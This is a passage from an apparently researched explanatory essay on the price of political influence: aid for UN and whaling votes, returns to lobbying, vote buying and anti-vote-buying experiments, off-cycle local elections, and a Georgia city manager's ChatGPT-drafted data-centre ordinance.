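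The increase in aid begins when a country joins the Security Council and ends when it leaves. If members received more aid only because they had become better known, the increase should fade slowly. It is also larger in important years. Marginal Revolution's *Bribery at the UN* (2006) describes how Kuziemko and Werker identified those years by counting New York Times stories about the council. During a crisis, the increase may reach $45 million from the United States and $8 million from the UN, according to GhanaWeb's *Vote buying in UN Security Council by any other form*.

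These sums don't show the price of a vote, because a member votes on many resolutions and would have supported some of them anyway, and an increase in aid doesn't prove that any vote changed. In *The Dirty-Work Hypothesis*, Dreher, Lang and colleagues come closer to a price by comparing aid with votes cast between 1946 and 2015. They found that allies of the United States receive more American aid when they vote with the United States.

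States may also be able to buy seats on the UN Security Council with foreign aid. Those that give more aid are more likely to be elected, according to *Foreign aid provision and election to the United Nations Security Council* (2025), but generous donors also tend to be rich and well connected, which could win them votes by itself.

The International Whaling Commission allows a cleaner comparison, because rival donors have opposed each other there over one issue for decades. In 2001, a Japanese official said Tokyo used the promise of aid to win support for whaling, Karmiol (2001) reported. The next year, Japan's alternate commissioner denied that Japan bought votes. He pointed out that India, which opposed whaling, got 187 times as much Japanese aid as St Vincent and the Grenadines, which supported it, according to Scoop's *False Vote Buying Allegations* (2002).

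The denial isn't convincing, because India had roughly 10,000 times as many people, so St Vincent received about fifty times as much aid per person. But very small countries often receive a lot of aid per person, so this doesn't prove the accusation either. Following each country over time is more informative. Japan appears to reward countries with aid for joining the pro-whaling group, and countries are more likely to join soon after the United States, Britain and France cut their aid.

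The pro-whaling side passed one of the commission's resolutions by a single vote. Its supporters included St Kitts and Nevis, Nicaragua and Palau, to which Japan had given $5.3 million, $10.2 million and $4.9 million respectively, according to the article *Japan's whaling 'shopping list'*. Any one of the three could have reversed the result by voting the other way. These sums are only a rough guide to the cost of swaying a vote, because Japan might have given the money anyway and the resolution was largely symbolic.

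### Tullock's puzzle

When Tullock posed his puzzle in 1972, American campaigns cost about $200 million, while government spending and regulation involved hundreds of billions. Ansolabehere and colleagues found that the puzzle remained three decades later:

| Industry | Political contributions in 2000 | Public money at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Defence | $13.2 million | $134 billion in procurement contracts |
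| Crops | $3.3 million | $22.1 billion in loans and price supports |
| Dairy | $1.3 million | Almost $1 billion in price supports |

Sugar is a more extreme example. In 1985 the House voted 267–146 in favour of the sugar subsidy. One economist estimated that without the industry's contributions, it would have voted 210–203 against. If he was right, about $192,000 bought a policy worth more than $5 billion over five years.

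But if such bargains were common, more companies should want them. Ansolabehere and colleagues report that 40% of the 500 largest American companies had no political action committee, a fund through which a company's managers can donate to candidates. A committee could give a candidate up to $10,000 per two-year election cycle, but the average contribution was $1,700.

They also reviewed nearly 40 studies of contributions and votes in Congress. In three out of four tests, money had no statistically significant effect or appeared to reduce support. Even a positive result may not mean that money changed votes, because groups give to politicians who already agree with them.

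Ansolabehere and colleagues analysed how often House members voted with the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, between 1978 and 1994, and scored each member out of 100. In the simplest analysis, an extra $60,000 from corporate political action committees moved a member's score by at most two points, whereas replacing the member with someone from the other party moved it by more than 30. When they compared members only with their own records at other times, the effect of money disappeared.

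The size of the typical gift fits the view that donating is a form of participation, much like giving to charity. About 21 million people gave an average of $115 each in the 2000 elections, too little to expect a favour in return. Even top executives gave only about $51 for every $100,000 they earned, close to the share of income given by the country as a whole.

This is a better explanation of why individuals donate than of why companies hire lobbyists. Companies now report spending about $4 billion a year on lobbyists, according to *Follow the Money* (Grotteria, 2023). The explanation also leaves out decisions that never reach a vote of the whole House.

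### Two estimates of what lobbying returns

In 2004, Congress gave multinational companies one year to bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of the usual 35%. Alexander, Mazza and Scholz (2009), in *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures*, estimated that companies lobbying for this tax break gained more than $220 for every dollar they spent, a return of 22,000%. Ninety-three large companies spent $283 million on lobbying and saved over $62 billion, according to a newspaper report quoted in Tax Research UK's *22,000%*.

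The calculation includes the entire tax break as a gain from lobbying, as if it would have had no chance of passing otherwise. If lobbying instead raised that chance from 60% to 70%, the expected gain would be $6.2 billion, or about $22 per dollar spent on lobbying. The estimated savings may also be too high, because many companies would have left their profits abroad rather than pay the full rate.

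The drugmaker Eli Lilly spent $8.52 million on lobbying and saved over $2 billion, The Christian Science Monitor (2009) reported, but the law might well have passed without Lilly's contribution. Mazza told the newspaper that nobody knows whether such returns are normal, because the benefit of lobbying is usually impossible to measure. A successful campaign for a tax break with a known value is unusual, and some companies probably lose money on lobbying, as WFIT (2012) noted in an interview with the researchers.

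In *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, Kang (2015) followed all 538 energy policies that fit her definition in the 2007–08 Congress, not only the 45 that became law. She grouped the main energy companies and trade associations into four coalitions (coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewables) and modelled how each coalition decided how much to spend on each policy.

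Kang estimates that lobbying changed a policy's chance of becoming law by an average of only 0.05 percentage points. Average returns were still 137% to 152% because the policies were worth so much. The coal coalition, for example, spent an average of $291,588 on each policy it lobbied on, and the average policy was worth $802 million to it. At those averages, the coalition would break even if its lobbying changed the outcome for about one policy in 2,750.

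### Average and marginal returns

The average return is the total gain divided by total spending. A company deciding whether to spend more should look at the marginal return, which is the gain from the last dollar spent. The two differ because the first dollars of lobbying achieve much more than later ones.

Kang's estimates for a lone coalition supporting a policy that would otherwise have no chance can be used to show this. If the policy is worth $800 million to the coalition, the expected gains are as follows:

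| Total spending | Increase in chance (percentage points) | Expected gain | Average gain per dollar | Gain per dollar added since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.005 | $40,000 | $40 | – |
| $66,000 | 0.017 | $136,000 | $2.06 | $1.48 |
| $3 million | 0.050 | $400,000 | $0.13 | $0.09 |

The first $1,000 a coalition spends returns far more than $1,000, but a coalition that went on to spend $3 million would lose most of that money. A sensible coalition would therefore spend very little, even on a policy worth $800 million. This offers an answer to Tullock's puzzle, because spending can be low and average returns high even when nobody has an incentive to spend more.

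The same pattern limits how much AI could help a lobbyist. In Kang's model, doubling the amount spent increases its effect by only about 22%. If AI tools halved the cost of lobbying work, a coalition could do twice as much for the same money, but its influence would grow far less.

Companies disclose their total lobbying spending but not how much they spend on each policy, so Kang assumes that each coalition keeps spending until an extra dollar would bring in exactly one dollar. Her answer depends partly on this assumption, and her results can't show whether companies really behave this way. They also leave out lobbying that keeps an idea from ever appearing in a bill.

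Grotteria suggests that lobbying also has a hidden cost. Shares in companies that lobby heavily earn 6–8% more per year than shares in companies that lobby little, which he interprets as compensation for political risk. When investors demand that compensation, the company pays more to raise money. But companies that already face more political risk also lobby more, so lobbying may not cause the whole difference.

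Kang estimates that blocking a policy is much cheaper than passing one. When a policy would otherwise be certain to pass, $3 million from a lone opponent lowers its chance by about 1.2 percentage points, about 24 times the effect of the same sum spent by a lone supporter. A bill has to survive committees, both chambers and the president, and an opponent needs to stop it only once. But the estimate for opponents is too imprecise to rule out no effect, and the difference may disappear under another version of her model. Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* describes a separate study of the 2009 US climate bill, which found that lobbying by companies that expected to lose from the bill was more effective than lobbying by those that expected to gain.

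### State and local government

The estimates of returns come from Congress, where federal law has required detailed lobbying reports since the 1990s. For the states, Ansolabehere and colleagues collected data on spending in governors' races from 1976 to 2000. Some states had no limits on contributions and others had strict ones, so they compared each state with itself over time. From these races and federal elections, they concluded that campaign spending depends more on incomes and the closeness of the race than on how much money a government controls. This makes it unlikely that most state campaign money is an attempt to buy a share of the budget, but the evidence doesn't measure what lobbyists achieve between elections.

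House Bill 6 allows a rough comparison between the costs of bribery and lobbying. If the bailout had no chance without the bribes and was certain to pass with them, the $61 million raised its chance of passing by 100 percentage points, at about $610,000 per point. Including FirstEnergy's penalty, the cost was about $2.9 million per point. In Kang's estimates, a lone supporter who spends $66,000 on lobbying pays at a rate of about $3.9 million per point, and one who spends $3 million pays at a rate of $60 million per point.

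The real gap is probably smaller, because the Ohio scheme succeeded, at least for a time, while Kang also counted failures. City councils and regional boards may be cheaper to sway than either legislature, since they have fewer members and attract less attention.

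## Field experiments and surveys on buying citizens' votes

Montesinos could see whether a congressman had changed parties, and he had the bribe on film. A campaign that pays a citizen for a vote usually can't see how the citizen voted, because the ballot is secret, and no court will enforce the bargain. A voter who cares only about money and the result would take the payment and vote as before, and a buyer who expects this has no reason to pay.

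*The Puzzling Practice of Paying "Cash for Votes"* (Murugesan and Tyran, 2023) reviews attempts to explain why so many candidates buy votes despite this enforcement problem. In a 2009 survey in Brazil, 28% of voters said they had recently received an offer. Without a secret ballot, the practice would be easy to explain, because each voter would have as much reason to sell cheaply as the neighbours who gave up their green space for three pennies.

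### Ways around the secret ballot

Some buyers try to make sure they get the votes they paid for. Philippine parties have reportedly asked voters for carbon copies or photographs of their ballots. For *Eat Widely, Vote Wisely*, Blattman, Larreguy and colleagues (2024) interviewed 438 brokers in Uganda, the local go-betweens who hand out a candidate's money. Of these, 28% said they had cast ballots on behalf of people they had paid. Enforcement may be less common elsewhere. For *Is Vote Buying Effective?*, Vicente (2007) surveyed people in São Tomé and Príncipe, an island country off West Africa. He asked those who knew someone who had been offered something for their vote whether the buyers had used any method of enforcement, and only 14% mentioned one.

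Other voters keep the bargain out of gratitude. Ugandans in focus groups said that money "softens people's hearts". In Paraguay, the economists Finan and Schechter used a game played for money to measure how strongly villagers return favours. Murugesan and Tyran report that a villager one standard deviation higher on this measure was 44% more likely to get an offer, so brokers seem to know who will keep the bargain.

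Voters may also treat a handout as information about the candidate. Where they doubt campaign promises, they may take cash in advance as a sign that the candidate will keep helping poor people after the election. The political scientist Eric Kramon played Kenyans radio recordings about invented candidates, and those who heard that a candidate gave handouts liked the candidate more. If this happens in real elections, a payment can win votes from people who only hear about it.

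Finally, a campaign can pay for turnout, which it can see, by paying its own supporters to vote or its opponents' supporters to stay at home. Vicente estimated that in São Tomé, moving from the lowest to the highest level of vote buying raised a person's chance of voting by 7%.

### Offers that weaken belief in secrecy

A buyer doesn't need to see a voter's ballot if the voter believes the buyer can find out how they voted. Ascencio and Chang (2024) argue in *Does vote buying undermine confidence in ballot secrecy?* that an offer can create this belief by itself. They asked 1,043 Mexicans to imagine an election in which a broker for the candidate they opposed either did or did not offer them goods. On a scale from 0 to 3, those who imagined an offer rated the broker's chance of finding out their vote at 1.22, compared with 1.04 for the others. The share who thought it not at all likely was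 34% among those who imagined an offer and 40.5% among the others.

Ascencio and Chang explain the effect with a model in which some candidates can monitor and punish voters and others can't. Only the candidate knows which type she is. If paying is worthwhile only for a candidate who can enforce the bargain, a voter who gets an offer will conclude that the candidate can enforce it. He then votes for her if the punishment he fears is severe enough.

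In one experiment, 70 students in Abu Dhabi played candidates and voters for money. A candidate had a 40% chance of being able to monitor votes. After a candidate offered to buy a vote, 83% of participants thought the candidate could monitor votes, compared with 10% without an offer. An offer raised a voter's chance of choosing that candidate from 6% to 63%.

The students were not being gullible. Candidates who could monitor made an offer about 64% of the time, and those who couldn't about 18% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a candidate who made an offer could monitor was therefore

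```
(0.4 × 0.64) ÷ (0.4 × 0.64 + 0.6 × 0.18) = 0.70
```

After Ascencio and Chang adjusted for how confident participants were, the average belief was 0.75. But an offer would have revealed less if more candidates had bluffed. The game also guaranteed that some candidates could punish disobedient voters, which may not be true in many real elections. The much smaller effect in the Mexican survey is probably a better guide to how much one offer changes people's beliefs.

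Guardado reports in *Do election handouts actually 'buy' votes?* that 82% of respondents in an African survey covering 31 countries thought it somewhat or very unlikely that powerful people could find out how they had voted.

### Payments per voter

*Temptation in vote-selling* (Hicken, Leider and colleagues, 2017) reports that in the Philippine city of Sorsogon in 2013, candidates for mayor and vice-mayor typically paid 250 to 500 pesos per voter, and candidates for the city council paid 20 to 100. *Combating Vote-Selling in the Philippines*, by the research centre J-PAL, gives the dollar equivalents. The table compares these payments with others, using rough national averages for income.

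| Place and year | Office | Payment per voter | Average income per person per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorsogon City, Philippines, 2013 | Mayor or vice-mayor | $5.57–$11.14 | About $8 |
| Sorsogon City, Philippines, 2013 | City council | $0.45–$2.23 | About $8 |
| São Tomé and Príncipe, 2006 | Parliament | $7.10 (median) | About $3.30 |
| São Tomé and Príncipe, 2006 | President | $4.20 (median) | About $3.30 |
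| Uganda, 2016 | President and parliament, paid by incumbents | About $1.10 (average) | About $2 |
| Uganda, 2016 | President and parliament, paid by challengers | About $0.70 (average) | About $2 |
| India, 2014 | Not specified | $17–$43 | About $4 |

In Uganda, Blattman and colleagues found that people received an average of 1,055 shillings from incumbents, counting those who got nothing. Only 28% received any cash from an incumbent, so recipients got about 3,800 shillings on average. Challengers paid 15% of people, and the same calculation gives about 2,300 shillings per recipient.

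The table is a poor basis for ranking countries. Other surveys found very different prices for the same country. For example, an earlier study that Blattman and colleagues cite put the median price of a Ugandan vote in 2011 at five times the average daily income, or roughly $10. The survey questions also differed. Vicente asked what votes cost in the respondent's neighbourhood, while Blattman and colleagues asked people what they themselves had received.

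Comparisons within one place are safer. The same residents of Sorsogon voted for mayor and for the council, so differences in wealth can't explain why a mayoral candidate paid several times as much as council candidates. The mayor runs the city government, while each councillor has only one vote among several. In São Tomé, where parliament chooses the government, votes for parliament cost more than votes for president. Buyers seem to pay more when the office has more power, which fits the idea that they consider what winning is worth as well as what price voters will accept.

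### From payments to changed votes

A payment changes nothing if the recipient already supported the buyer, or if the recipient takes the money and votes for someone else. The cost per net vote is therefore

```
(payment + cost of delivering it) ÷ share of recipients whose vote changes
```

Suppose a candidate in São Tomé pays 100 people $4.20 each. Fifty would have voted for him anyway, 30 take the money but don't vote for him, and 20 switch to him. He has spent $420 to gain 20 votes, or $21 per net vote, which is five times the payment. If only five people had switched, each net vote would have cost $84. Brokers' wages would raise the cost further. In Uganda, incumbents employ several layers of staff above the village brokers, and where a bribe is about a dollar, delivering it may cost more than the bribe.

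In the Ugandan survey, 12% of respondents took cash from one candidate and voted for another. Between 28% and 43% must have taken cash from someone, depending on how many took it from both sides, so roughly 30–40% of recipients voted against a candidate who had paid them. (Anyone paid by two rivals for the same office could vote for only one of them.) The other 60–70% voted for a candidate who had paid them, but many may have already planned to, so the payments could have changed anywhere from none to more than half of recipients' votes.

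Several surveys suggest that the effect of handouts on votes is close to zero. Guardado and the political economist Leonard Wantchékon compared people in Benin, Kenya, Mali, Uganda and Botswana who received handouts with similar people who didn't, and found little difference in how they voted. *Do gifts buy votes?* covers 17 elections in sub-Saharan Africa and 20 in Latin America, and also reports a limited effect on average.

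These comparisons could miss a real effect if brokers pay people who would otherwise be less likely to support their party. Suppose that 50% of unpaid people support the party, but only 30% of paid people would have supported it without the money. If the payments raise this to 50%, the two groups will support the party at the same rate, even though one recipient in five has changed sides. Guardado and Wantchékon matched people on characteristics that a survey can record, but a broker who has lived in a village for decades knows things about its voters that surveys don't cover. Their comparison would also miss any votes won from people who heard about the handouts but didn't receive one.

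Even if handouts achieve little, candidates may be afraid to stop giving them. Murugesan and Tyran describe research on a local election in Mumbai, where candidates believed it was risky not to pay voters while their rivals were paying. The rivals' spending may then cancel out, as much of the advertising does in an American presidential race.

### Three campaigns against vote buying

Because researchers can't randomly assign bribes in a real election, they can instead randomly assign a campaign against vote buying and see whose votes change. Vicente did this before São Tomé's presidential election of July 2006, with sponsorship from the National Electoral Commission. In 40 of 50 randomly chosen areas, his team distributed 10,000 leaflets explaining that vote buying was illegal. The team also told people that accepting a gift mattered less than voting according to their conscience. It interviewed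 1,034 people before and after the election.

People who have just read a leaflet against vote buying may give the answers they think its authors want. Vicente therefore handed out the leaflet before asking about the previous election, which it couldn't have affected. If the leaflet changed only what people were willing to say, their answers about the previous election and the current one should have changed in the same way.

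The campaign reduced the perceived influence of money on votes by 17–21% of the answer scale. Its effect on how often people saw vote buying was about half as large and less certain. The published version, Vicente (2014), also reports lower turnout and a gain for the incumbent. Green, in *Brief 20*, reports that turnout fell by 3–6 percentage points, the incumbent gained nearly 4%, and the opposition lost nearly 4%.

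The challenger had entered the race late and did most of his buying in the final weeks, so Vicente concludes that the campaign mainly made his payments less effective. This is some of the best evidence that bribes win votes under a secret ballot. But only ten areas did not receive the campaign, and in the 2007 version the effect on official results was borderline statistically significant. A shift of this size would not have changed the winner, since the incumbent led by almost 22 points.

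In Sorsogon, Hicken and colleagues tested whether a promise could stop people from selling their votes. They randomly assigned 883 voters to three groups and showed all of them a short video against vote selling. They invited one group to promise not to take money from any candidate, and another to promise to vote according to conscience even if they took money. The third group made no promise. Slightly more than half of those invited to promise agreed.

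The researchers couldn't observe sales, so they measured vote switching. People rated the candidates before the election and reported their vote afterwards. Anyone who didn't vote for their favourite counted as a switcher. In the council race, 47.1% of the group that made no promise switched. The invitation to refuse money reduced switching by 10.9 percentage points. This average includes people who declined to promise, so if the invitation affected only those who agreed, it reduced their switching by about 21 points.

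In the races for mayor and vice-mayor, where payments were much larger, the same invitation had almost no effect. Hicken and colleagues argue that people who only wanted to look honest would have hidden their switching in these races too. Voters may keep a promise when offered a dollar but break it when offered ten. But the races also differed in other ways. For example, voters could choose up to four council candidates, which gave them more chances to switch.

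The promise to take the money and ignore it worked significantly less well. In the mayoral and vice-mayoral races, 33.7% of the people who made this promise switched, compared with 26.4% of those who made no promise. Hicken and colleagues suggest that some people accepted money they would otherwise have refused, because they underestimated how much it would influence them.

The Ugandan trial was far larger. Before the 2016 general election, an alliance of civil society groups campaigned in 1,427 villages with leaflets, posters, automated calls and meetings at which residents could resolve to refuse bribes. Blattman and colleagues randomised the campaign across 918 parishes (groups of villages), leaving about a third without it. They surveyed 28,454 people after the vote.

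Vote buying did not fall. Incumbents paid about as much as before, and people in the campaign's villages were about 10% more likely to receive gifts from challengers. Many villages had resolved to "eat widely, vote wisely", meaning to accept gifts and then vote freely. These resolutions were about twice as common as resolutions against selling votes. Challengers' brokers saw a chance to compete in places that incumbents had dominated. Incumbents' brokers had little reason to warn their candidates, who might then have moved the money elsewhere.

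Blattman and colleagues estimate that in a parish where the campaign reached every voter, the president's vote share fell by 3.2 percentage points and the vote share of sitting members of parliament fell by 4.2. Estimates based on the official results are less precise than those based on the survey. The effect had disappeared by the 2021 presidential election.

The campaigns helped the incumbent in São Tomé, where the late payments came mostly from the challenger, and helped challengers in Uganda, where incumbents bought most of the votes. Telling voters that they owe nothing for a bribe seems to hurt whichever side depends more on bribes. In Uganda the campaign also made it easier for challengers to buy votes, so an organisation that counted only bribes would have judged it a failure.

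### Would Americans sell their votes?

Few Americans ever receive an offer for their vote. In a YouGov survey of 1,000 adults just before the November 2016 election, 2.7% said that a candidate, party or campaign worker had given them a gift or favour. A similar survey two years later found that some such gifts were things like pens.

The 2016 survey also asked people whether they would take $25 to vote for a particular candidate for Congress, and raised the offer each time they refused. Twelve percent would accept $25, 19.8% would accept $100 or less, and 32.1% would accept $1,000 or less. Only 4.5% would accept $25 to vote for a particular presidential candidate. The surveyors asked about the presidency in a single question instead of a series of rising offers, so the difference doesn't prove that a presidential vote would cost more.

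If these answers were accurate, the price would rise quickly with the number of votes. A buyer who offered 1,000 people $25 each would get 120 acceptances for $3,000. Offering $100 would get 198 acceptances for $19,800. Each of the 78 additional votes would cost about $215, because the first 120 people would also get $100 instead of $25.

But the question was whether people would accept the money, not whether they would then vote as agreed. Some who said yes presumably supported the candidate already. No one in the survey risked prosecution or had to trust a stranger, which would make it easier to say yes, but some may have been ashamed to admit they would sell. The answers are therefore a poor estimate of the market price of a vote.

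These surveys are more useful for comparing groups. In the 2018 survey, which used paid volunteers from an online platform, 6.6% of people who gave living in a democracy the highest importance rating said they would sell their vote for $25, compared with 14.1% of everyone else. Americans also don't look unusually reluctant to sell. In separate surveys, 5% of Russians would accept about $16, and 11% of rural Brazilians about $21. If willingness is similar in countries where vote buying is much more common, a shortage of sellers probably isn't what keeps it rare in the United States. When the website voteauction.com invited Americans to offer their votes for sale in 2000, more than 15,000 people registered, though at least one called it a political statement. Four states took legal action to close the site.

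Buyers also risk punishment. Under federal law, paying for a vote can bring a $10,000 fine or up to five years in prison. As on a committee, the risk of being reported grows with the number of people approached. Even if each person had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting the offer, a buyer who approached 1,000 voters would have a 63% chance of being reported. In an election that a few dozen votes can decide, a buyer might approach only 50 people, and the chance would be about 5%. Electronic transfers, like those a network in Moldova used to pay voters, may save on brokers, but they leave a record of each payment and still don't show how anyone voted.

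## Observational studies of low-turnout elections and local boards

A few dozen votes are most likely to decide an election when hardly anyone votes, and the United States has many such elections. It has roughly 90,000 local governments, with nearly half a million elected officials between them. These governments include cities, counties, school districts, and special districts that each run a single service such as water or libraries. About four in five local elections are off-cycle, meaning they take place on a different day from the main state or national election.

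No official body collects turnout figures for all local elections. In *The Timing of Local Elections*, Berry (2024) compiled figures from various researchers. In *Election Timing and Public Policy*, Berry and Gersen (2011) calculated turnout in about 4,100 California school board elections.

| Election | Turnout |
|---|---|
| Mayors of 144 large cities, 1996–2011 | 26% (average) |
| Mayors of 46 major cities, 2011–2015 | 20% (median) |
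| California school boards in even years, 1996–2004 | 33% |
| California school boards in odd years, 1997–2003 | 13% |
| Michigan school boards, from a 2001 report | 8% (average) |
| Special districts in Nassau County, New York | Often under 5% |

These percentages aren't strictly comparable, because some are shares of adult citizens and others of all adults. But in Nassau County, the same precincts had 44% turnout for governor in the same year. The county's local elections took place on 24 dates, none of which coincided with the major November elections.

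Low turnout reduces the number of votes an outsider needs to win. Suppose a California school district has 20,000 adults and one candidate leads by ten percentage points. In an off-cycle election with 13% turnout, the lead is 260 votes, so about 130 people would have to switch to erase it. At 33% turnout, the lead is 660 votes and about 330 people would have to switch. If every vote cost the same to win, the off-cycle election would be about 60% cheaper to sway.

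However, a vote may not cost a campaign the same amount in every election, because people who turn out for an off-cycle school board election probably care about schools and may have already made up their minds. Opponents can also benefit from low turnout. In the example, 17,400 adults stay at home when turnout is 13%, and a rival could erase the lead by getting 1.5% of them to vote. Berry and Gersen point out that this threat limits how far officials can favour a narrow interest, even when few people usually vote.

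### Groups that always vote

Anzia (2011), in *Election Timing and the Electoral Influence of Interest Groups*, argues that organised groups gain most from low turnout. Their members with a lot at stake vote whatever the date, so they make up a larger share of voters when other people stay at home. In an example district, 100 teachers who always vote would cast 1.5% of the ballots at 33% turnout and 3.8% at 13%.

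A group can also bring its supporters to the polls. Anzia notes that 500 extra votes are much more likely to change the result when 10,000 people vote than when 40,000 do. In an off-cycle election, the group may be able to contact every likely voter, and few other campaigns compete for those voters' attention.

When groups disagree, low turnout favours the largest and best-organised one, so an outsider with no members in a district doesn't automatically benefit. A company, for example, would have to build its own organisation, win over the existing one or defeat it. In many school districts the strongest group is the teachers' union, whose members help elect the people who set their pay.

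Anzia compared teachers' pay in 672 school districts in eight states where some districts vote off-cycle and others don't. After adjusting for district size, family income and other differences, she found that off-cycle districts paid new teachers 1.5% more, teachers with a master's degree and ten years' experience 3.8% more (about $2,072 a year in California), and teachers at the top of the pay scale 4.2% more. This pattern fits earlier research suggesting that unions do more for senior teachers than for new ones.

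But a strong union might win both higher pay and a favourable election date, in which case the date wouldn't have caused the higher pay. Anzia adjusted for the share of teachers in the largest union, which she calls a crude measure of union strength, and the results barely changed.

### When the dates moved

Berry and Gersen followed the same districts over time. All California school boards held their elections in odd-numbered years until a 1986 law allowed them to move to even years. About two-thirds had moved by 2008. Moving an election raised turnout by more than 150%. If low turnout had given teachers' unions much of their power, teachers' pay in the districts that moved should have fallen behind pay in those that didn't.

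| Average salary of a comparable teacher, in 2008 dollars | 1987, before any district moved | 1999–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Districts that stayed in odd years | $62,516 | $63,433 |
| Districts that moved to even years | $60,517 | $60,845 |
| Difference | $1,999 | $2,588 |

The pay gap between districts that kept off-cycle elections and those that switched grew by only $589 after the dates moved, or just under 1% of the average salary. In the later figures, pay is about 4% higher in the off-cycle districts, close to the effect Anzia found, but most of that gap already existed when every district voted in odd years.

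Even this could be an overestimate, because districts chose whether to move, and those that wanted to save money on elections may also have wanted to hold down pay. Counties had to approve each move and sometimes refused because their ballots were already crowded. The number of elected offices in a county in 1987 thus affected whether a district could move, but there was no obvious reason for it to affect teachers' pay years later. Berry and Gersen therefore used only the differences in timing that this number predicted, and estimated that the date had no effect on pay. The estimate is imprecise, with a range of 3% in either direction.

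They also checked whether off-cycle elections improve schools, as they might if off-cycle voters are better informed. Schools in districts with even-year elections scored 7.2 percentile points higher on tests, but most of this gap reflected differences between their pupils. In the 12 districts that changed their election dates while comparable scores were available, scores did not clearly change.

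Another test comes from Texas, where a 2006 law forced about 20% of school districts to hold their elections on the same day as national ones. Anzia reports in *The Election Timing Effect* (2012) that these districts then gave teachers significantly smaller raises. Berry and Gersen put the Texas effect at about one percentage point, similar to their estimate before they adjusted for districts choosing their own election dates. An effect of around 1% is therefore more believable than Anzia's original figure of over 3%.

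A 1% effect is modest as education policy but could be worth a lot to a union. If a district pays 500 teachers $62,000 each, a 1% raise is worth $310,000 a year. A union that secured the raise by spending $50,000 on a board election would get its money back in about two months.

### Teachers and older voters

Kogan, Lavertu and Peskowitz (2018), in *Election Timing, Electorate Composition, and Policy Outcomes*, looked directly at who votes. They collected data on more than 10,000 local referendums on school taxes and bonds in California, Ohio, Texas and Wisconsin. For most of these referendums, they also had voter records that identified people licensed to work in schools.

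School employees made up a larger share of voters in special elections, which have the lowest turnout, but the increase was small. In Ohio, where it was largest, their share rose from about 5.5% in presidential elections to about 9% in special elections. The average margin was at least 8% of the vote in every state, so school employees could rarely have decided the result by themselves. These figures leave out friends and relatives a union might mobilise, but they include many people who had left teaching or worked in another district and so had less at stake.

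The share of older voters changed much more. People aged 65 and over cast 35% to 39% of the votes in presidential elections, and their share was 8 to 16 percentage points higher in special elections. In California, Ohio and Wisconsin, school taxes and bonds were 10 to 18 points less likely to pass in special elections than in presidential ones, but in Texas they were 15 points more likely.

Texas freezes a homeowner's school property taxes at 65, so older voters there can support new school spending without paying for it. If teachers had decided these elections, low turnout should have helped school taxes pass in all four states. The results make more sense if older voters decided the elections. However, school districts chose the date of each vote and may have picked different dates for different kinds of proposal.

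Voters can judge what a tax proposal will cost them, but they may know nothing about the candidates in a board election. To explain why off-cycle elections raise teachers' pay, Kogan and colleagues suggest that older voters, who rarely have children at school, may follow the union's endorsements or pay little attention to what the board later agrees with its staff. Either would give the union more influence over the board than its members' own votes could.

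This might also explain why moving the elections changed so little. If ordinary voters follow union endorsements too, raising turnout may not weaken the union, as Kogan argued in an interview with Education Week (2023).

These averages can hide individual elections that a small group could have decided. In a 1997 school board election in Charter Oak, California, the margin was 89 votes, and school employees cast 108 votes, about 6% of the total. Low turnout makes results like this more likely, but few of the thousands of contests that Kogan and colleagues studied were nearly as close.

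Off-cycle elections may also weaken voters' control over sitting boards. Brookings' *Test scores and school boards* describes a study of California boards in which better test scores helped incumbents win re-election in presidential years but made no difference in other years. *Off-Cycle and Out of Sync* found that board members' political views were closer to their constituents' in districts with on-cycle elections.

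*Election Dates and Voter Knowledge*, by Hajnal and colleagues, found that on-cycle voters knew about as much about local issues as the few people who vote off-cycle, which is evidence against one possible advantage of off-cycle elections. In Dal Bó's model of committee bribery, members who don't expect voters to punish them are cheaper to bribe. A board elected off-cycle could therefore be cheaper to sway after the election as well as during it, though none of these studies measured how much swaying one would cost.

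### Who speaks at council meetings

Most decisions by small bodies attract little public attention. In *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech*, Martin and Venugopal (2026) used AI to transcribe and analyse more than 25,000 city council meetings in 115 California cities between 2015 and 2024. The median meeting had 12 speakers from the public. Only about one in 1,000 registered voters spoke in a given year, and people who spoke at more than one meeting accounted for 62% of all appearances.

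The speakers averaged four years older than other registered voters and were more likely to be men, Democrats and homeowners. About 62% were white, compared with 46% of other voters. Meetings elsewhere can draw even fewer comments. The University of Michigan's *City council meetings amplify broader civic voices* (2026) reports nearly 1,560 comments at about 260 meetings in 15 Michigan cities, or about six per meeting.

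Ten organised people could therefore nearly double the number of speakers at a typical California meeting, but it is unclear whether they would change any votes. San Francisco's planning commission is more likely to approve a project when more of the comments favour it, according to a research summary by the housing advocacy group California YIMBY. This could be because commissioners listen to the comments, or because better projects attract both supporters and approval.

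Speakers are also a poor guide to what residents think. Einstein, Palmer and Glick (2019) found in *Who Participates in Local Government?* that speakers at planning and zoning meetings around Boston opposed new housing far more than the general public did. In the California meetings, people commenting on land use leaned slightly in favour of development, but Martin and Venugopal could not separate ordinary residents from developers and their representatives.

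Speaking in person costs time and travel, which AI does little to reduce. Many California councils let people comment by video or telephone during the pandemic, and 61 of the 96 that did so had stopped by the end of 2024. Fewer people spoke after the change, though the mix of speakers did not clearly shift. (Written comments, which software can produce in bulk, don't have this natural limit.)

The outcome is rarely in doubt by the time a California council votes. About 87% of votes were unanimous, and only about 1% of proposals failed. On a five-member council that votes 5–0, an outsider would have to switch three members to change the result. In roughly 7% of votes on land use and zoning, a single member could have produced a tie or changed the outcome. But land use and zoning also drew the most speakers, so residents may be watching many of the votes that would be easiest to reverse.

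### A chatbot drafts an ordinance

Since councils pass nearly everything they vote on, it may be easier to influence a decision while someone is still writing the proposal. Few people may be involved at that stage, especially in a small city. In Kingsland, Georgia, which has about 20,000 residents, the city manager, Lee Spell, often does work that a larger city would give to a lawyer, a grant writer or a press officer.

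In December 2025, Spell heard that someone might want to build a data centre in Kingsland, which had no rules for such projects. He found regulations proposed in another Georgia county and told ChatGPT to rewrite them for Kingsland, according to Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026). He had a draft in less than a minute. The chatbot wrote or edited most of the ordinance, including its standards for water and noise. Less than three months later, the council passed it 3–0 with one member absent. Before the vote, one member praised the work and said he didn't know who had put it together.

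Nothing suggests that anyone outside the city government tried to influence this ordinance. But an interest group could benefit from a similar staff shortage by offering a busy official a ready-made draft. AI might make such an offer less valuable, because the official can now get a competent draft for free without a lobbyist. An AI draft could also include rules from sources that neither the official nor the council has checked.

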